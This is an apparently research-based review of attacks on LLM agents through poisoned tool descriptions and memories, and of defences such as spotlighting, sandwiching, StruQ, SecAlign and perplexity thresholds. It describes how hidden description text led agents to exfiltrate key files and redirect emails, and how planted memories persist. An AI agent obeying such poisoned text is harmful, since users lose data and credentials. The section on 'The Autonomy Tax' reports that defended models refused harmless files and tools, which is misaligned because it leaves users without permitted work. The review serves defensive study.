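# Defences against tool and memory poisoning in LLM agents: what structured prompts, perplexity thresholds and semantic filters catch and miss

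## How tool descriptions and memories enter an agent, and how they are poisoned

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) plans steps toward a user's goal and calls other software, known as tools, to carry them out. Tools can let the agent search the web, read a mailbox, run code or move money. Each tool comes with a tool description, a short natural-language text that the model uses to work out what the tool does and when to use it. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, which make up their long-term memory.

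Tool descriptions and memories are both plain text that the model reads as part of its input. In tool poisoning, an attacker plants or alters a tool description so that the agent acts for the attacker. In memory poisoning, an attacker causes the agent to store false or harmful content and use it later. Structured prompts defend against poisoning with markers or reminders meant to separate instructions from data. Perplexity thresholds reject text that scores too high on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the text is to a language model. Semantic filters judge text by its meaning, and other defences limit what a text can cause the agent to do, whatever its wording. How well any of these defences works depends a good deal on how the poisoned text got in and what it looks like.

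### One session, step by step

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, describes an agent's work as a loop of retrieving, interacting and writing. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the software first searches the memory for anything relevant, such as a note on how this user likes to make payments. In the benchmark's notation, the retrieved text is $c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the request in session $t$, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory after the previous session, and $\rho$ is the memory system's search method. The software then passes the request and the retrieved text together to the model.

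Then the model plans. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each step as a draw from the model given the running state (the conversation and results so far) and the descriptions of all the tools the model can see. The outcome is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its inputs. After a call, the software runs the tool and adds the output to the running state, and the model plans again. Here the agent would open the mailbox, read the invoice and call the bank's payment tool. When the session ends, the agent updates its memory, $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $\tau_t$ is the record of the whole session, including tool outputs, and $U$ is the memory system's extracting, rewriting and merging.

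By this point the model has read the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's one-sentence request, an old note of uncertain origin, tool descriptions written by whoever published the tools, and an invoice from the supplier.

All of this reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies two resulting weaknesses. The model has no structural way to tell instructions from data, so it may follow a sentence on a web page that looks like a command. It also cannot reliably tell which source a sentence came from once text from several sources shares a context. Developers put labels and role markers around the pieces, but these are also tokens. Training can make a model more likely to respect them, but nothing enforces them.

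Tool descriptions can also enter the system prompt, where text has privileged status. According to *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, the company's API builds a system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any system prompt the developer supplies. Text written by a third party can therefore appear beside the developer's own rules. Microsoft's incident-response team wrote in June 2026 that changing a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt, and that companies should review both with the same rigour.

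### How an agent finds a tool, and how one description steers another tool

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which outside servers offer tools and their descriptions. When the agent's software requests it, a server returns a list of its tools, which may change over time. The specification requires the software to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional hints about its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It doesn't settle which servers deserve trust, and the rule applies to the software around the model, while the model still reads the descriptions. The MCP project concedes on its blog that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's, and adds that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session rather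 than on any one server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

An agent with a very large tool library cannot practically read every description for every request. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the usual two-step solution in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*. In the retrieval step, one encoder turns the user's task $q$ into a vector, a second encoder does the same for each tool document $d_j$, and the software keeps the $k$ documents whose vectors are closest to the task's. In the selection step, the software gives the model a single input containing an opening instruction from the developer, the task, the $k$ retrieved descriptions and a closing instruction, in that order.

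Joining here means placing one text after another. The model outputs the name of the chosen tool. For a malicious tool to be chosen, its description must resemble the task closely enough for the retriever to keep it, and the model must then choose it over the others. If an agent has only a few tools, the software can skip retrieval and give the model every description, including the attacker's.

A poisoned tool can do harm without being selected, because the model reads all the visible descriptions while it plans, and one tool's description can change how the model uses another. Shi, Wang and colleagues formalise this attack as replacing the descriptions of some tools without changing any tool's code. The attack succeeds if, at some step, the agent takes the attacker's action instead of what it would otherwise have done. In their example, a user asks for a bank transfer, and the poisoned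 description of an account-backup tool makes the agent add a step that emails account details to a stranger, even though the backup tool itself never runs.

Every test case in *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark built on real MCP servers, is designed so that a legitimate tool already on the server does the harm and the agent never executes the poisoned tool. In the largest group, 725 cases, the poison alters the inputs of a legitimate call, such as one that sends an email the user asked for. A defence that examines only the tools an agent calls will therefore never examine the poisoned one.

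Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) brought the attack to notice. The security company's researchers connected Cursor, a coding assistant, to their own server, which offered a tool for adding two numbers. Hidden instructions in the tool's description led Cursor to read private key files and send their contents out through an extra input of the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window did not show the full input. In a second experiment, the researchers connected a trusted server with an email tool alongside the malicious one. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about email, which led Cursor to send the user's messages to the attacker even though the user had named another recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

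The same notice describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved the tool. Microsoft's June 2026 account illustrates a version of this with a hypothetical finance department. An invoice-checking tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its description now includes an instruction to attach unpaid invoices to each call. Microsoft says attackers were using the techniques against enterprise agents in 2026 but names no affected organisation.

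### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues divide an agent's long-term memory into facts about the user or the world, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures, which are sets of steps the agent can load and follow. Procedures matter most to an attacker because they directly govern what the agent does. The same paper identifies four channels through which an agent writes to memory, distinguished by what triggers the write and what determines the content.

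The first is explicit instruction. The agent reads an instruction in its context to remember something specific, and stores that information as given. Developers intend these instructions to come from users, but a model that cannot tell where an instruction came from may also follow one in an email.

The second channel is a standing policy. The system prompt contains a general rule, such as to save whatever seems relevant or insightful, and the model applies it to incoming content. A false statement that looks useful meets this rule as well as a true one does, so the content doesn't need to include a command to save it.

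The third is summarising history. When a conversation exceeds the model's context window, or a session ends, the agent summarises what has happened and stores the summary. The prompts for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so a claim repeated across several inputs can look important and be kept. Outside content also takes up space in the context window, which gives an attacker some influence over when the agent summarises.

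In the fourth, the agent writes up its own steps as a reusable skill after completing an unfamiliar task or recovering from an error. If an attacker has inserted a malicious step into the run, the skill will include it. Some agents refine their skills with use, and Dash and colleagues point out that such an agent treats every step that ran without error as validated, so later versions keep the malicious step and build on it.

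The agent stores what it was told only in the first channel. In the other three, the model decides what is worth keeping and often rewords it. This matters for filtering because the text that ends up in memory may be quite different from the text that arrived. Yang and colleagues allow for this in *MemoryDojo* by sorting stored poison into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep only part of it.

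Agents also differ in how readily they save memories and how they read them back. Hermes, one of two agent systems that Dash and colleagues tested, puts a snapshot of its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. The other, OpenClaw, reads memory only when the model calls a search tool. Hermes also saves more freely. Both habits make memory more useful but also easier to poison. On the paper's benchmark, MPBench, Hermes stored the poison in 66.67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.25%.

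### Poison that lasts, and poison that does not look like poison

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them instead of the user's wishes. Invariant Labs classes tool poisoning as a special form of prompt injection. Poisoning differs from a one-off injection because it persists. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user's preference and has the agent forward outgoing invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context, so the attacker needs only one successful write.

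If an agent retrieves a poisoned memory entry, acts on it and then records what it did, the new record may also carry the poison. Deleting the original entry would not remove the poison from that record. *MemoryDojo* counts persistence, when the original entry resurfaces, separately from propagation, when a later copy does.

Tool descriptions instead persist because the text stays on the attacker's server, and the agent rereads it in each session while the server remains connected. The description is also present at every planning step, whereas an injection hidden in a tool's output appears only after the agent has called that tool. Shi, Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance of existing injection defences against poisoned descriptions to this continuous influence. Their own defence, Tool-Guard, tries to reduce that influence by having the model plan over separated groups of tools.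 Disconnecting the server ends the exposure, provided nothing from it has already been saved to memory.

The other distinction that matters for defences is between explicit and implicit poison. Explicit poison contains a visible command, such as an instruction on a web page to remember that the user prefers to skip a login check. Implicit poison reads like an ordinary description or fact. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network document that lists a fraudulent web address as the standard place to re-enter a password. The sentence contains no command and would be proper if the address were genuine, so a reader needs information from outside the text to know that it is harmful.

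Dash and colleagues use the terms strong-signal and weak-signal, which differ slightly from explicit and implicit. They count repetition aimed at the summarising step as a strong signal because a classifier could detect the pattern, even if no single sentence is a command. *MCPTox* also uses "explicit" and "implicit", but to describe how an attack is triggered. An explicit attack takes effect when the user asks for the function that the poisoned tool imitates, and an implicit attack takes effect while the agent is doing some other task.

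Implicit poisoning of tool descriptions overlaps with advertising. Shi, Wang and colleagues observe that honest publishers also tune their descriptions so that agents will find and choose their tools. When a description oversells a tool, the wording alone may not show whether an attacker or a marketer wrote it.

### What the attacker can do

Most of the research assumes that the attacker is an outsider with limited powers. In the tool-selection paper, Shi and colleagues assume the attacker can publish a tool on an open platform and study the platform's public guidelines, but cannot see the user's requests, the other tools, the retriever or the model, or send test queries to any of them. In the paper on cross-tool poisoning, the attacker is somewhat more powerful and can either tamper with the descriptions of minor, loosely supervised tools, such as a weather service, or run the server that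 offers them. In that paper's experiments, around 40% of the tools in each test environment are poisoned, which gives the attacker more to work with than control of a single weather tool would.

For memory poisoning, Dash and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt, impersonate the user or watch the model's reasoning. They also exclude memories shared by several users. The attacker can only place content where the agent will come across it, in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs. Yang and colleagues allow the attacker only one addition to one tool result, with no further action afterwards.

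Real attackers have not kept to these limits. In February 2026, the security firm Socket published research on a malware campaign called SANDWORM_MODE. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that the attackers published 19 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Once installed, the code wrote a rogue MCP server into a hidden folder and registered it as a trusted provider in the settings of several coding assistants, including Cursor and Windsurf. The server offered three tools, whose descriptions contained the injected instructions, according to SC Media's account of Socket's analysis. The instructions were meant to make the assistant collect access keys and other credentials and send them out without the user noticing. SecurityWeek's *New ‘Sandworm_Mode’ Supply Chain Attack Hits NPM* reports that the registry has since removed all the packages.

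CrowdStrike does not say how many assistants obeyed the descriptions, and the malware also stole credentials by ordinary means, so it is unclear how much damage the descriptions caused on their own. The case does show that criminals have built tool poisoning into working malware. It was also hard to detect from outside, because coding assistants legitimately do many of the same things. Of 14 behaviours that CrowdStrike's engineers investigated, only nine produced a usable signal, and only two were distinctive enough to justify alerting customers.

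Microsoft (2026) reported on 10 February that 31 companies had tried to plant promotional claims in AI assistants' memories, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Its researchers found 50 distinct prompts designed to do this while reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. They put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. Ready-made software for building such buttons was freely available and marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

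These were attempts, and Microsoft notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Because all of the prompts were explicit, Microsoft could advise security teams to search for links containing words such as "remember". That search would be much less likely to catch a company that planted a plausible fact instead.

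Neither incident fits the outsider model. The makers of SANDWORM_MODE already had code running on the developer's machine. The companies in Microsoft's report got their text into the user's message box with a single click, a route that Dash and colleagues exclude. A defence that sorted emails and web pages perfectly but trusted whatever arrived as the user's request would have let the companies' prompts through.

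### How researchers score a defence

Tests of these defences often use four measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The miss rate is the share of malicious texts that a detector passes as clean, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Accuracy on clean tasks, which many papers call utility, is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly when nobody is attacking it.

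An invented test has 100 attacked tasks, each with its own poisoned description, and 1,000 clean descriptions. Without a detector, the agent obeys the attacker in 80 of the attacked tasks, an attack success rate of 80%. A detector then flags 60 of the poisoned descriptions and 20 of the clean ones, so its miss rate is 40% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. With the detector, the attack success rate falls to 36%, so the residual share (success with the defence divided by success without it) is 45%. Some useful tools are now missing, so the agent completes 87 of 100 ordinary tasks instead of 90, and accuracy on clean tasks falls from 90% to 87%.

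The detector in this example caught 60% of the poisoned descriptions but stopped only 44 of the 80 attacks (55%) that would have worked without it. The descriptions it missed were, on average, more likely to work than the ones it caught. A miss rate counts every malicious text equally, whether or not it would have changed the agent's behaviour, so a detector can score well by catching clumsy attacks that would have failed anyway.

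Ordinary task scores don't help detect an attack, because the attacker wants the agent to finish the user's task with one extra step added. In Shi, Wang and colleagues' tests of cross-tool poisoning on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the agent still completed most of its tasks while under attack.

Papers also define "attack success" differently, especially for memory attacks. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the poisoned instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the store, and they separately report how often a stored entry influences a later session. Yang and colleagues use the term only for the session in which the poison arrives. They measure later harm by behavioural reach, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. These figures can differ widely. For example, if half of all attacks reach the memory and two fifths of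 those entries later steer the agent, a reported success rate of 50% corresponds to lasting harm in 20% of attacks.

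## Structured prompts and models trained to ignore injected instructions

The easiest way to defend an agent is to add markers or reminders to its prompt that indicate which text the model should follow, without changing the model itself. Developers can also retrain the model to follow the markers, which takes more resources. Researchers developed both methods for ordinary prompt injection, where the attacker's text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool's output. Tool descriptions and memories are harder to defend because the agent is supposed to act on them.

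### Delimiters, reminders and the sandwich

Delimiters are markers that show where a piece of text begins and ends. In a common version called spotlighting, the agent's software wraps each tool output in a pair of markers and adds an instruction to the system prompt to treat everything between them as data, never as instructions. The model should then use an invoice total in the output but ignore an order to forward the invoice. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, uses fixed markers. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, draws a random marker for each run, so an attacker who wrote the injected text beforehand cannot forge it.

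A reminder is a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to disregard every command except the user's. It doesn't mark which commands came from the user, so the model has to infer this.

In the sandwich layout, the software repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. An agent that has just read a web page sees the original request again before it plans the next step, which should bring it back to the task if something on the page has diverted it. Sandwiching needs no training and no second model, but repeating the task after every tool response lengthens the input.

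The protection from spotlighting and sandwiching depends entirely on how the model reacts to the words they add. *MetaPI* points out that neither method examines the untrusted text or blocks tool calls. Both are usually applied only to tool outputs, so a poisoned tool description reaches the model unmarked.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested delimiters, reminders and sandwich defences in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*. They built ten agents for jobs such as IT administration and investment analysis. They then planted commands in tool responses to make the agents call an attacker's tool, and counted an attack as successful if the agent made the call. The table gives averages over 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

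| Defence | Attack success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.98% | 29.46% |
| Delimiters | 24.96% | 22.52% |
| Reminder | 26.31% | 26.63% |
| Sandwich | 28.04% | 28.29% |

Nearly all of the small gain from delimiters came from one model. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, they cut attack success from 59.00% to 23.75%. Across the other twelve models, average attack success barely changed, from 25.40% to 25.06%. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two best models at the tasks, attack success rose by about four percentage points, and Claude's score on clean tasks fell from 100% to 90%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models interpret text by its context and meaning rather than treating a marker as a hard boundary.

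The benchmark puts delimiters around the user's request to show the model what to obey and leaves the untrusted text unmarked, which is the reverse of spotlighting. Seven of the 13 models completed fewer than 11% of the clean tasks, and an agent that can hardly use its own tools may also fail to use the attacker's. Most importantly, the commands were in tool responses, not tool descriptions, so the results bear on tool poisoning only indirectly.

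### Prompt rules against poisoned descriptions and memories

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack closer to tool poisoning. The attacker publishes a tool whose name, description and list of inputs make agents prefer it to legitimate tools. This text is implicit poison because it contains no command. The harm comes when the agent calls the tool and hands over personal data. The attack has a targeted version, in which the attacker knows the agent's field and usual tools, and an untargeted version, in which the attacker knows neither.

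The paper tests two defences. The first is a system prompt guardrail, a set of rules requiring the agent to reject tools that look adversarial or anomalous. The second is query rewriting, in which a model rewrites the user's request to keep its purpose and remove anything an attacker has inserted. The figures below are attack success rates.

| Model | Targeted, no defence | Targeted, guardrail | Targeted, rewriting | Untargeted, no defence | Untargeted, guardrail |
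|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.58% | 89.00% | 90.50% | 83.10% | 60.80% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.80% | 90.40% | 96.93% | 76.55% | 57.60% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.54% | 94.46% | 94.92% | 38.95% | 33.40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.43% | 77.14% | 81.15% | 23.10% | 11.17% |

Rewriting predictably did little, because the attacker never touches the user's request. The same rewriting lowered success by 6 to 26 points against an explicit attack that appended a command to use a certain tool. The guardrail helped noticeably when the attacker knew nothing about the agent's work, perhaps because a general-purpose tool looks more out of place among specialised ones than a tool written for the field. Even so, more than half of these untargeted attacks worked on Gemma and Llama.

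Newer tests of the sandwich on poisoned tool descriptions gave similar results. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026), published in November, reports results for ten attacks through tool metadata on MSB, a benchmark for MCP security. With the sandwich, the success rate stayed the same for five attacks, rose for three and fell for two. Each change was about six percentage points, probably one test case out of sixteen. The average success rate was 68.1% without the sandwich and 68.7% with it. The sample is small, but an effective defence would have lowered these rates.

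A safety reminder in the prompt can help keep poisoned instructions out of an agent's memory, but it does little once they are stored. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tests a reminder placed both before and after the user's prompt. While the agent reads outside content, the reminder instructs it not to save rules from that content unless the user confirms them. In later sessions, it instructs the agent to ask before doing anything that might disclose information because of a stored rule. Agents with the reminder saved far fewer poisoned memories from images and PDF files, with a smaller reduction for plain text. Once a poisoned memory was saved, however, attack success in later sessions hardly changed, even though the agent had explicit instructions to check with the user first.

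### StruQ: separate channels and a retrained model

If models don't respect markers reliably, developers can train them to. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *StruQ*, short for structured queries. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a malicious user types part of a database command into a form. The lasting fix for SQL injection was to send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that data could not run as a command. StruQ is meant to do the same for language models.

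An application using StruQ passes the prompt and the data as separate inputs to a front end, which joins them with reserved special tokens. The front end also deletes any copies of these tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot insert them there. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one copy can join the two halves of another.

The model still has to learn what the markers mean. Ordinary instruction training teaches a model to follow instructions wherever they appear, so Chen and colleagues start from a model without that training and fine-tune it on their own mixture. Half of the examples are ordinary ones. In a quarter, they add an instruction from some other example to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they first add a fake answer and imitation markers, so that the real task seems finished and a new one seems to begin. (Examples that have no data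 part stay as they were.) The target answer always responds to the genuine instruction and ignores the planted one. If $x$ is an input with a planted instruction and $y_w$ is the target answer, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which simply makes the target answer more probable.

On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023, StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less, including some that had succeeded 96% of the time without it. Answer quality hardly changed. Automated attacks succeeded more often. The success rate of one method, which uses a second language model to keep revising the injection, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which needs access to the model's internals to search for effective strings, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama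 and 56% on Mistral.

The paper attributes these failures to automated attacks adapting the injected text to the task, whereas hand-written attacks used the same text for every task. Of the injections that the second language model wrote against StruQ, 68% were close in meaning to the user's own instruction. Chen and colleagues concede that StruQ doesn't seem to generalise fully to such injections. This is relevant to tool poisoning because a poisoned tool description is almost by definition close to the user's task. Otherwise the agent would have no reason to consider the tool.

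### SecAlign: training on good and bad answers

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with StruQ's, argue in *SecAlign* that StruQ shows the model the answer it should give but never the one it should avoid. SecAlign trains the model on both. Suppose the prompt asks for a summary of a hotel review, and someone has added a question about tides to the end of the review. The secure answer, $y_w$, summarises the review, and the insecure answer, $y_l$, explains the tides. Developers can generate such pairs automatically, without human labelling, by mixing examples from an existing dataset.

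The training then uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. For any answer $y$, let $r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big).$$

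Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two are identical, so $r$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to give the secure answer and less likely to give the insecure one.

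SecAlign is a training method that changes the model's weights. Unlike a filter, it doesn't inspect, flag or remove incoming text when the model runs, so it has no miss rate or false-alarm rate. Researchers can measure only how often the trained model follows an attacker's instructions and how well it still performs its intended tasks.

In the paper's own tests on five models, no hand-written attack succeeded. Attacks that searched for effective strings mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, at least four times less often than against StruQ. The strongest one succeeded 8% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tests covered only single answers, without tool calls or planning over several steps.

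### How both did against a malicious tool

Shi and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign against ToolHijacker, their own attack on tool selection. The attacker adds one malicious tool to the library and tries to make the agent choose it for a particular kind of task. The test used two libraries, MetaTool with 199 benign tools and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, the team chose seven target tasks and wrote 100 phrasings of each. In one version of the attack, a language model wrote the malicious tool's description, and in the other, an algorithm adjusted it token by token.

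Neither StruQ nor SecAlign gave the agent useful protection. Under StruQ, it chose the malicious tool in 92.71% to 99.71% of cases, depending on the library and the version of the attack. SecAlign did slightly better, with a range of 87.43% to 96.71%. The agent picked a correct tool at most 11.57% of the time.

The team used models released by the StruQ and SecAlign projects but didn't say which ones. StruQ's were Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and SecAlign's included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the results apply to small models from 2023 and 2024. Each percentage is also based on seven malicious descriptions, which the team tested with many phrasings of the same requests. The selection prompt already had a prompt-level defence, a sandwich with instructions both before and after the list of tools. The same descriptions also got past most of the detectors the team tried.

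StruQ and SecAlign don't retrain the retriever, so neither could stop the attack at the retrieval stage. The malicious tool was among the retrieved tools at least 95% of the time.

### Why the training misses poisoned descriptions

StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions in the data channel, but in most agents tool descriptions don't arrive through that channel. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the successor to SecAlign, treats the list of tools and the rules for calling them as part of the trusted system prompt. It says that its method offers no protection when the agent itself has to decide which part of the input to follow, and it assumes that an attacker cannot alter trusted messages. An attacker who writes a tool description breaks that assumption, and the model has been trained to obey the part of the input that contains the poison. Poisoned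 memories cause the same problem in agents that load their memories into the system prompt, as Hermes does.

A developer could move the tool descriptions into the data channel, but honest descriptions contain many instructions, such as when to use the tool, which inputs it needs, and sometimes which other tool to call first. A model that ignored all of these would be a poor agent. The model would have to learn which instructions are legitimate, and it cannot determine that from the position of the text.

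Implicit poison is a further problem, wherever the text sits. The training examples combine a genuine task with an unrelated one, so the model learns to pick the right task out of two, but implicit poison offers only one. If a user asks for today's exchange rate and a malicious tool claims to have the most up-to-date rates, nothing in the description conflicts with the request. An agent that chooses the tool is doing what the user wanted, as far as it can tell. Shi and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, noting that their descriptions contained no jarring instructions, only text about the task and what the tool could do. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on agents that work with professional documents, makes a similar point about spotlighting, which gives the model no signal when the poison looks like ordinary document content.

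### What the training costs an agent

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (March 2026) argue that this kind of training also harms agents that nobody is attacking. They ran defended and undefended models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. They examined the first step, when the agent has seen only its instructions and the user's request, and measured how often agents finished within ten steps. They also measured how often the models refused harmless technical documentation that contained security terms such as "bypass".

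| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless texts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 54.5% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 36.1% |

Both defences broke the first step. StruQ's models mostly produced tool calls that the software couldn't read, and SecAlign's refused to use the tools. When a user asked for a quarterly report in a folder, for example, the SecAlign model replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for listing them. The agent's software treated each refusal as an error and tried again, usually with the same result, until the agent ran out of steps.

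The completion figures are probably too high, and the first-step figures are more convincing. In every row of the paper's results, the share of tasks completed and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%. This suggests that a task counted as complete whenever the agent stopped before running out of steps, even if its work was wrong. That would also explain how StruQ's Llama model failed the first step 77% of the time yet completed 80% of its tasks.

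Li and Zhao also claim that the training makes models less secure. On 289 adversarial prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. Many of these prompts are closer to jailbreaks than to injections, because the user is the one trying to get the model to do something harmful, such as write realistic dialogue about software exploits for a novel. StruQ and SecAlign were designed for cases where the user is honest, not to stop jailbreaks, so the figures are weak evidence about injection. They may still matter to a developer who was relying on the original model to refuse such requests.

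### Meta-SecAlign, and the tests of 2026

SecAlign's developers, Chen and colleagues, found the same damage. Their *Meta-SecAlign* paper reports that Llama-3.3-70B completes 59.8% of AgentDojo's clean tasks without a defence and 6.2% after SecAlign training. They traced much of the drop to SecAlign's training, which always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data and so taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model responded to it with an empty message.

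Meta-SecAlign changes SecAlign's training in two ways. It puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data, so the model can't learn to identify them by position. It also takes the training answers from the undefended model itself, whereas SecAlign used an old dataset whose answers came from a weaker model. Training then focuses less on imitating another model's style and more on telling instructions from data.

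With both changes, the 70B model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, and attack success fell from 14.7% without a defence to 1.9%. That clean score is higher than the undefended model's, an improvement that seems peculiar to this model and that the paper does not fully explain. The 2026 version of the paper adds Qwen3.6-27B, released in April 2026. Its attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, while its clean score fell only from 89.7% to 87.6%. Li and Zhao likewise found almost no damage from Meta-SecAlign. The 8B version made a valid first move 94.8% of the time and completed 85.6% of its tasks. Most of the "autonomy tax" therefore seems to come from faults in the earlier training recipes rather than from the approach itself.

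Meta-SecAlign defends well against ordinary prompt injection with few drawbacks, but it is weaker against a determined attacker. GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70B model, and Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection remains unsolved. AgentDojo's attacks arrive in tool outputs, so the low figures on that benchmark don't show that Meta-SecAlign can resist a poisoned tool description.

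Two papers from late 2026 test SecAlign directly on poisoned descriptions, with different results. *Subverting Tool Arguments* tests SecAlign-trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters against two earlier implicit attacks, AttackMove and MCP-ITP. Success rates fell to between 0% and 37.5% on MSB, and to between 0% and 16% on *MCPTox*. Both attacks had succeeded 81.2% of the time in the paper's undefended MSB test. The training can therefore stop some implicit poisoning, which the ToolHijacker results alone would not have suggested. In *SEAL* (2026), however, a tool-poisoning attack still worked on a SecAlign model, according to the paper because it made the malicious call look like a helpful step in the user's task.

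The attacker's goal may explain some of this difference. The attacks in *MCPTox* try to make the agent use a legitimate tool for something the user never asked for, which a model trained to stick to the user's request has some chance of detecting. In ToolHijacker and *SEAL*, the harmful choice looks like a good way to carry out the request. This is only a plausible explanation, because the models also differ and no test has yet compared the two kinds of attack on the same trained model.

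Attack success can also be low because a model fails to call tools correctly, particularly if the model is small. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% for the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign on its AgentDojo set-up, but the undefended Llama-3.1-8B also scored 0%. Each model completed only two of 40 clean tasks. In one example, the undefended model wrote a plan in ordinary prose where the software required a formatted tool call, so no tool ran for either the user or the attacker.

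## Perplexity thresholds

Defensive prompts and defensive training both rely on the model to handle untrusted text properly after reading it, whereas a perplexity threshold screens the text before the model reads it. A second language model scores how unpredictable the wording of a tool description is, and the agent's software rejects the description if the score is too high. This needs no examples of past attacks and very little compute. *SCI-Defense* (2026), a system that protects AI search rankings from manipulation, runs the check locally with GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters.

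Perplexity thresholds rely on the assumption that at least part of an attacker's text will look odd. That was fair for the attacks that inspired the method, which added strings of near-gibberish to a prompt, but it is a poor assumption for tool descriptions, because an attacker who wants an agent to choose a tool has good reason to describe it clearly.

### How the score works

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

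$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, 2.83. If the last token had a probability of 0.01 instead, its negative logarithm would be 4.61, and that one change would more than double the perplexity to 6.32.

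The same token has much less effect in a longer text. If the pattern of 0.5 and 0.25 continues for 40 tokens and only the last one drops to 0.01, perplexity rises from 2.83 to about 3.07. A threshold low enough to catch this text would probably also catch many ordinary ones. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, a short malicious string can go undetected in a long and otherwise normal description.

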